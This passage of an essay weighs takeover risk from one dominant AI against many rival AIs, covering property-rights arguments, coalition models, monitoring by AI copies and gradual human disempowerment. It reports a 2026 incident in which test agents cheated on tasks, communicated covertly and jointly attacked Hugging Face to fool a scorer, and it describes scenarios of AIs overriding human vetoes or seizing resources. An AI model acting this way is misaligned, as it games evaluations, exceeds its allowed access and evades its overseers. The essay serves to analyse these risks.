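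Sabotage that does little damage is also tempting. By Powell's reasoning, even a small expected shift in power can justify an attack when fighting destroys little, so there might be frequent attacks instead of a stable standoff. Katzke and Futerman, who wrote before the proposal appeared, warned that a state might attack a rival's AI project because it believed it could keep the conflict limited. They thought the option of conventional or cyber weapons might make an attack more likely, since using them would seem less likely to bring full retaliation. If the attacker were wrong, an attempt to prevent one state's dominance could start a war between great powers.

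The threat also depends on the speed of take-off, because a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could leave rivals no time to respond. During a gradual take-off, states would have more time but might disagree about which improvement justified an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they recognise that states would have to work to maintain it. They want states to agree on how sabotage would escalate, place large data centres away from cities and promise not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AIs that would report only whether a project broke the rules, and hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept them.

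## Whether restraint among AIs protects humans

AIs that don't attack one another could still rob or kill humans. An AI may avoid attacking equally powerful AIs because they can retaliate, but humans may be too weak to do so. In the AI Futures scenario, humans keep the Earth because one of the three AIs bargains on behalf of the United States and its allies. If no AI represents humans, they are safe only if the AIs' reasons for respecting one another's property also apply to people who cannot fight them and have nothing useful to sell.

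### Hanson's case for shared law

Robin Hanson thought a shared law could protect humans. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responded to a workshop where most participants had agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared living among robots to moving to another country. An emigrant would look for work, cheap goods and little crime, and would care much less about how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Hanson concluded that, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want robots that are productive and obey the law.

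Hanson argued that once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. They will have few skills to sell, so they will mainly need neighbours who respect their property. He thought that if robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, the humans' "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

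Hanson did not explain why the robots would use one law for everyone. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, a post he last edited in January 2026, offers a reason. Assadi, who is chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that AIs that robbed humans would have to wonder which of them would be next. Together, the two posts make this argument:

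1. AIs need property and contract law to deal with one another.
2. The same law covers humans.
3. Robbing humans would make every AI's own property less secure.
4. AIs therefore leave humans and their property alone.

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights depends partly on the value of human labour, but this argument works even if humans live entirely on rents and dividends. It requires AIs to own property, since an AI that owns nothing has no stake in the law.

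### Whether AIs would need property law

Property law lets agents plan around what each controls, and gives them a reason to invest because they can keep what they produce. Assadi doubts that property law depends on human instinct. Hunter-gatherers generally expect a hunter to share his kill, and some groups have ridiculed, shunned or murdered skilled hunters who refused. He infers that large societies protect property because doing so solves a coordination problem, and AIs would have the same problem.

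Assadi accepts that a single dominant AI would have no self-interested reason to leave human property alone, so his argument depends on a take-off slow enough to produce many AIs. He puts the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software at only 5% to 10%, partly because it would leave no time to build more chips. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that it is hard to predict whether there will be one powerful AI or several. Several AIs might also merge or build a joint successor, which would leave them with no more use for property law than a single AI.

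AIs that could verify each other's intentions might not need much property law. Assadi doubts that such checks would ever be reliable enough to make property law unnecessary. If he is right, separate AIs would still need rules about who owns what, and they would have to decide whether those rules protect humans.

### What AIs would lose by robbing humans

Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure would make everyone else fear for their own property and give them less reason to work and invest.

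Assadi's main evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and eliminated private trade. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though the world war and the civil war must account for some of this.

Whether a loss like this would deter AIs depends on how much humans own. Suppose the AIs can take everything from humans without a fight, but the resulting distrust permanently destroys some of the total wealth. The AIs as a group gain only if the humans' share was larger than the share destroyed. If humans own 1% of everything, a loss of just over 1% makes the robbery unprofitable. If humans own 90%, the AIs gain even from an 80% collapse, because they end up with 20% of the original wealth instead of 10%.

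Humans would be in most danger if they lost the power to resist while they still owned most of the world. In a soft take-off, the AIs might have built up so much wealth by then that they would gain little from robbing humans. In a hard take-off, they could become overwhelmingly strong before they had earned anything.

The calculation assumes that robbing humans makes AIs distrust each other. The Bolsheviks attacked private property in general, so their failure is weak evidence about what happens when the powerful rob one group and protect everyone else.

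### Whether AIs could write humans out of the law

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily respect each other's property but not humans' property. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from people. Likewise, an AI that took human property could still be trustworthy to other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have ways of building trust that humans cannot use, such as inspecting one another's minds or jointly designing an AI to represent them. Humans could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

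Assadi's main answer is that AIs will become obsolete too. He imagines three kinds of AI, with the weakest only slightly safer than humans. If the others robbed humans, the weakest AIs would see that they could be next. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could protect everyone who still produces something and rob only those who don't. Assadi replied that the weakest AIs would probably also stop being useful one day but still own their savings.

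How much this worries an AI depends on its patience. Suppose robbing humans would add 1% to its wealth today, but would establish a rule under which it loses everything when it becomes obsolete in 50 years. If the AI gives each year 95% of the weight of the year before, the later loss counts as a loss of about 8% of its wealth today, so it should refuse. At 90%, the later loss counts as about 0.5%, so the AI should join in.

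An AI that expects to upgrade itself forever has no reason to fear such a rule. Assadi asks why humans couldn't keep upgrading themselves too. Filan thinks this would be harder for humans, because an AI is much easier to examine and alter than a human brain.

AIs might also adopt a rule that protects obsolete AIs but not humans. This possibility is the strongest objection to Assadi's argument, because an AI can become obsolete but will not become human. It could support robbing humans without fearing that the same rule would one day allow others to rob it.

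Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world in this way. He expects many different AIs to work with humans in mixed organisations, and sees no reason why their coalitions should split AIs from humans. It might also be hard to separate human property from AI property. If a company has human shareholders, AI managers and loans from other AIs, seizing it could break contracts between AIs. A soft take-off would give such ties more time to form. However, AIs that wanted the humans' shares could agree to compensate only the AI lenders.

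AIs could also dispossess humans legally. Hanson himself warned that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the existing inhabitants prosper. If AIs taxed only humans' wealth, at 2% a year, and humans saved none of their income, humans would have 13% of their wealth left after a century. Other AIs might find this much less alarming than a sudden seizure.

### Retired people and dispossessed peoples

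Retired people are the closest human parallel to Hanson's future, because they keep their property although many no longer produce anything. But younger people expect to grow old themselves, and retired people can vote and often have children who care about them. Assadi puts little weight on the comparison because human norms about old people are so specific.

The Cherokee are a less encouraging example. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt more efficient farming so that they would need less land and the United States could take the rest without harming them. The Cherokee changed their farming and made treaties with the federal government, but Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to what is now Oklahoma.

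Assadi argues that this also harmed the United States, because other tribes trusted its offers less and the wars against them became more costly. But white Americans kept trusting one another's property rights, and their economy kept growing. The argument for human safety depends on robbery damaging trust among the robbers, but this robbery mainly damaged trust between the two groups.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which conquerors gained by taking everything. In the nineteenth century, Europeans killed many of the inhabitants in a brief war and moved the survivors to a penal colony. He attributes this to the vast difference in technology and to what he sees as the lack of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate.

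Conquerors have often let the conquered keep some of their property. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands until 1948, the year after British rule ended. But these houses could help the British govern, whereas obsolete humans might have no comparable service to offer AIs. Assadi concludes that AIs are more likely to rob humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly encounters human society than if AIs gradually join human society.

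He also points out that Amazon does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, although Amazon is far better organised. But a state stronger than Amazon protects the seller. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that humans would end up with almost all the power, though nobody could say when or how. The example is extreme because mice cannot understand a contract, but owners who cannot defend their property do need someone powerful who is willing to defend it.

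### Whether weak humans are worth attacking

Some people think AIs would leave humans alone because humans would be weak. AIs could become far richer than humans by selling their labour, and a billionaire has little reason to fear or rob a worker on the minimum wage. Weak groups can also do damage before they lose, as many insurgencies have, so AIs might let humans keep a share no larger than what a war would destroy. Filan noted that richer AIs would have more for humans to destroy, but might also be much better at protecting it.

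Humans would still hold resources that AIs could use, including land, energy and the metal in cities. A billionaire would gain almost nothing by robbing one worker, but AIs acting together could take the property of billions of people at once. AIs might also harm humans without meaning to, as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest.

### Humans between rival AI coalitions

Humans might be safer if the AIs are divided. Two rival coalitions might both want human support, because humans could offer chip factories, power stations or legal authority. Human support alone would decide the contest only if it exceeded the gap in strength between the coalitions. Humans would also need to know whether the coalition they backed would turn on them after winning.

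In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, any group with more than half of the power can remove everyone else. Humans might survive under this rule even without a trustworthy ally. Suppose one AI has 49% of the power, another has 48% and humans have 3%. Either AI could defeat the other with human help, but it could then remove the humans, so humans should refuse to help. The two AIs could together remove the humans, but the weaker AI would then face a rival with more than half of the remaining power, so it refuses as well.

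Humans survive in this example because the AIs cannot trust each other. If each AI had exactly 48.5% of the power, they could safely combine against the humans, since neither would have more than half afterwards. They could also combine with 49% and 48% if they could make binding promises.

Yudkowsky has long rejected the hope that many equal AIs would keep humans safe by checking one another. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), one of Yudkowsky's concerns is that the AIs would cooperate well enough to act as a single agent. They might have checks and balances among themselves but still act towards humans like an unchecked government.

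If the AIs merged their goals, each would expect at least as much as it could have gained through conflict. Humans could gain almost nothing through conflict, so by that standard they would get almost nothing. Bayesian Investor doubts that a merger would work so neatly, since AIs may not have precisely defined goals.

One could make a similar case against lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers understand each other better than most defendants understand either, yet they do not usually conspire against defendants. But a lawyer who did so could lose clients or go to prison. An AI might likewise expose a plot to humans in return for a reward, as conspirators sometimes betray a coup. It could count on the reward only while humans had enough power to punish the plotters and protect the informer.

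### Why copies are not independent

Many AIs may also provide less of a check than one would expect from their number. Suppose ten AIs watch for a plot, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If they are copies of one model and share a blind spot, all ten will miss it 20% of the time. Likewise, a goal that leads one copy to join an attack may lead the rest to join too.

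Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies working towards the same goal as a single AI. Copies with different tasks, memories or instructions may still come into conflict. A million copies of one model could therefore behave like one agent in some situations and like several in others.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone on their own tasks, isolated from one another. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their investigation of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations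 that study risks from AI.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

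Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group's research and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

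The agents also developed rules for working together, including ways to claim ownership of shared tools or ask other agents to stop. But they violated Hugging Face's property, which makes this a small example of AIs keeping order among themselves, however imperfectly, without respecting the property of outsiders. It does not show that they would have robbed humans to enrich themselves, because they were trying to pass a test and had no property of their own to protect.

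The incident is also weak evidence about cooperation between AIs with different goals. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had different tasks, but nearly all had the same goal of finding a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes they carried this habit over to situations where it had not allowed them to communicate. It found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

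Even these copies did not behave as a single agent. OpenAI describes agents that blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Impersonation became enough of a problem that the agents developed a way to sign their messages. They could also influence one another for the worse. One agent hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, but another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

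Humans responded slowly. An OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about it. The investigation covered only a short period and did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, and most appear not to have used the board.

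The investigation also shows how hard it is to use AIs to check other AIs. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. These copies often accepted without question the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying by the copies but could not rule it out, since other copies of the same model had joined the attack. A monitor from a different model might be more independent, though two different models had worked together here.

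## Comparing the risks of one dominant AI and of many

Self-interest would not reliably lead either a dominant AI or a group of rival AIs to spare humans. People who want to make AI safer disagree about which outcome to aim for. The choice depends on how many AIs would share human values, whether one friendly AI could protect humans or one hostile AI could destroy them, and whether humans would keep any influence if nobody attacked them.

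### Four combinations of speed and number

A hard or a soft take-off could end with one dominant AI or with several.

| Take-off | Outcome | Plausible route | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | One AI | The leader strikes before its rivals can defend themselves | Humans get only one attempt at giving it good values |
| Hard | Several AIs | Theft or close competition keeps rivals level | AIs fight or strike deals too fast for humans to intervene |
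| Soft | One AI | A company or government absorbs its rivals over years | Whoever controls the AI rules permanently |
| Soft | Several AIs | Research spreads, and many firms and states run their own AIs | Humans gradually lose influence |

The second and third combinations are less familiar but also plausible. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the take-off lasts about a year at most, yet three powerful AIs survive it. One reason is that a Chinese company more than six months behind catches up by stealing the leader's model. The AIs agree on how to divide space before the White House hears about their plan.

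*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a partial example of power concentrating slowly. In its "Big AI" scenario, people come to depend on AI assistants, the United States restricts open models after a series of deepfake crises, and investors favour closed systems. A few firms end up in control of the technology. In one ending, even governments can no longer challenge these firms, although none of them has attacked anyone.

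### One draw or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare one dominant AI with many AIs in a thought experiment where each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, which here means sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population because they think the allies could act on humanity's behalf, and that humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

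Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how many must be aligned to protect humans. Suppose one is enough, and each of five independent AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41, about four times the chance with a single AI. Now suppose that each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, but a single hostile one is enough to cause disaster. All five must then be aligned, which has a probability of 0.59, compared with 0.9 for a single AI.

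| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI | Five AIs, one ally is enough | Five AIs, the majority decides | Five AIs, one enemy is enough for disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The first row shows how much the thought experiment relies on a minority of AIs being able to protect humans. If the majority decided, humans would have about a 1% chance with five AIs and even less with a larger population, so they would have better odds with a single AI.

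The true figure may be between the last column and the others, because a hostile AI might try to cause a disaster and fail. If humans are safe unless a hostile AI succeeds, five AIs with a 10% chance of being aligned are safer than one if each hostile AI's chance of success is below 41%. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, the limit is 21%. Developers who are good at alignment therefore have less reason to want several AIs. A hostile AI's actual chance of success depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence, which is also the main uncertainty in the lag-attack-defence model.

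The AIs might also divide the future among themselves. In a large population of AIs, humanity's allies would then get about a tenth of all resources, while a single AI would give humanity a 10% chance of having everything. The expected share is the same in both cases, so someone who wants as many resources as possible to serve human values should be indifferent between them. Someone who mainly wants humans to survive should prefer the tenth, because humans could live well on far less.

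### Why the draws are not independent

These calculations assume that each AI's values are independent of the others'. But companies train their models on much of the same text using similar methods, so a flaw in a common method could make all of them hostile. In AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, two hostile AIs descend from the same American model. The Chinese AI is a retrained copy of the model, which was stolen, and the American AI that becomes its partner is a successor to it.

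Success can spread in the same way. In the scenario, the company that builds the aligned AI draws on a competitor's research into reading a model's internal workings.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five AIs turn out alike and a 50% chance that they are independent. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 0.41 under full independence to 0.25. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five are aligned rises from 0.59 to 0.75. Shared methods therefore make five AIs more like one, which is bad if humans need at least one aligned AI and good if they need all five to be aligned.

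Making AIs more varied also has a drawback. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a method that aligns one design may not work on another. If greater variety lowered each AI's chance of being aligned from 90% to 80%, the chance that all five are aligned would fall from 59% to 33%.

### What could go wrong with one

If a dominant AI has bad values, nobody can correct it. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, notes that with a single AI, developers must get alignment right on the first attempt. With several AIs, the others might contain a hostile one while developers tried again. As long as every failure was survivable, five attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one success, and more if developers learned from their failures.

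An AI that obeys its makers perfectly could still be dangerous if its makers are a small group. Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If an AI did all of these jobs, the group could ignore everyone else, and the AI could keep enforcing the group's wishes after its members had died. This danger is easy to miss in the thought experiment, where an AI counts as aligned only if it shares the values of humanity as a whole.

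*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists several dangers of one organisation having ultimate power. People inside it would compete fiercely, and ruthless people might win. The organisation would be a single target for attack or extortion. It would also test its AI less thoroughly than many rivals would between them, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to go unnoticed.

The essay also argues that unipolar governments have historically tended towards totalitarianism and genocide. This is weaker evidence, because no past government has ruled the whole world, and many of the worst ones had powerful foreign rivals. Their record is better evidence about unchecked power within a country than about the number of powers in the world.

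### What could go wrong with many

Several AIs could harm humans by fighting each other, even if many of them were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could be a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer.

An annual risk accumulates. If the chance of a war that destroys humanity were 1% a year, humans would have a 37% chance of surviving a century. After about 230 years, their chance would be below the 10% they have under a single AI in the thought experiment. At 0.1% a year, their chance would take about 2,300 years to fall that far, which might be long enough to find a lasting settlement.

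Weapons would also be harder to control with many AIs. In the Centre for Future Generations scenario "Take-off", a Chinese company publishes a superintelligent AI that anyone can run. A terrorist group uses a copy without safeguards to plan a virus attack on an airport. Intelligence agencies, which have powerful AIs of their own, notice in time to stop the virus from spreading widely, though a few travellers die. The agencies would have to contain any later attacks as well.

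Competition may also reduce the chance that any of the AIs is aligned. AI Futures Project expects a closer race to push companies to use more computing power to make their AIs more capable and less to make them safe. But it also expects some benefits, because companies would release powerful models sooner to raise money, and the public would notice the dangers earlier. In its scenario, one company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9% after its AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die.

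If one aligned AI is enough for a good outcome, rushing would have to greatly reduce each project's chance of alignment to cancel the advantage of having several projects. Five rushed projects would need only about a 13% chance each to match a single unhurried project with a 50% chance. But if one misaligned AI is enough for disaster, the five would need about an 87% chance each.

This pressure comes from the number of projects during the take-off, and many projects may race even if only one AI is left at the end. The earlier model of two racing states suggests that the race might even be fiercest when everyone expects a single winner.

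### Losing influence without a fight

Humans could lose control of their future even if no AI attacked them or broke a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradual improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems need people to function. A government would no longer have to keep enough of its taxpayers and soldiers content if it depended on AIs instead.

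Competition drives this process. Imagine two groups of companies that start at the same size. The first lets AIs make every decision and grows by 10% a year, while the second has people review the decisions and grows by 8%. The second group's share of the total falls from 50% to 29% after 50 years, and to 14% after a century. Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent this, because owners who want to keep up would tell their AIs to stop waiting for human approval.

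The same arithmetic applies to the AI allies in the thought experiment. If they spend part of their income on humans, they have less to invest, so their 10% share could shrink each year. They might avoid this by investing everything now and helping humans later, if humans could wait.

People may begin to lose control while they still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with independent AIs. If such teams do better than people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, important work will gradually come to reflect those values less. In one ending of the "Take-off" scenario, AIs run whole organisations and human leaders merely approve their recommendations. People become healthier and richer but feel that they no longer control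 events.

Whether this would be a catastrophe depends partly on whether humans could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, just as an airline passenger does not need to fly the plane. But a passenger can choose another airline, and humans would need a comparable way to change course.

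Responses to Kulveit and colleagues differ on how likely this future is. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic blog post, calls it a major part of the problem even if humanity survives the more dramatic dangers. Its author knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, is more critical of such scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. The feedback in them only makes matters worse, he argues, whereas real people notice what is happening, organise and push back. He expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

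AI Futures Project's scenario includes some of this resistance. After the hospital deaths, people protest in several states, the company withdraws its AI, and Congress passes a law requiring safety tests. Such resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it may not be enough to keep humans in control. Jedlička himself expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and a country that restricts it could fall behind. A soft take-off would give opponents more time to organise, but everyone could also become more dependent on AI in that time.

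A single AI could also take away human influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI required to protect human welfare might still find it worthwhile to remove people's power to overrule it, because this would barely affect their welfare as the AI measures it. A world with one dominant AI would therefore avoid the competition that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but people might still lose their influence.

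### Which outcome to aim for

Those who favour several powerful AIs do so cautiously. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that readers who think one AI is safer can reverse their recommendations. They also say that encouraging more AI projects would make it more likely that several AIs survive, but less likely that humanity decides not to build such AIs or manages to detect and disable them. They are more confident about tools that find and repair software flaws automatically, which would protect humans as well as AIs.

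*Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes an even weaker claim, that a world of many powers might be the lesser evil and deserves more attention. Its author hopes that personal AIs could negotiate for people and help them keep agreements. Large groups might then escape races that none of their members want, without handing power to a central authority.

The case for a single power starts from the same dangers. One authority could keep dangerous weapons out of everyone's hands and would have no rival to race against, so it could develop AI as slowly as safety required. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also reports a more political argument that the United States may have a brief chance to secure Enlightenment values worldwide before a rival such as China catches up or sabotages its efforts.

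These benefits depend on the authority staying well governed. If courts, voters or member states have enough independent power to remove its leaders, the world is still partly multipolar. Otherwise, the authority's good behaviour depends on the values of whoever controls it. Trying to create such an authority could also provoke a preventive attack by countries that do not trust it.

A third group thinks that several AIs would soon become one, through either conquest or merger. Yudkowsky, for example, worries that many AIs would cooperate well enough to act as a single agent. If the chance of the AIs becoming one were 5% a year, it would probably happen within 14 years, and the values of the final AI would matter more than the number of AIs at the start.

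Millidge thinks a lasting balance among several AIs is more likely. He expects each increase in intelligence to bring smaller gains, hardware to take time to build, and competitors to stay close together. These are good reasons to doubt that one AI would pull far ahead, but they do not rule out a merger, which is easiest to negotiate when the parties are nearly equal.

If the AIs become one through war, the winner might have less than a 10% chance of being aligned, because war would favour AIs that are good at fighting and care little about bystanders. A negotiated merger could instead give humanity's allies a weight in the joint successor roughly proportional to their power.

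The other ending of the "Take-off" scenario illustrates what might happen if AIs give human welfare a small weight. The most advanced AIs have conflicting goals but avoid open conflict because they fear destroying each other. They build a joint successor, and because a few of them care about humans, it sets aside protected zones that together are about the size of North America. The people there are healthy and comfortable, but they may not leave and have no say in what happens outside. By 2196, only 220 million of them remain.
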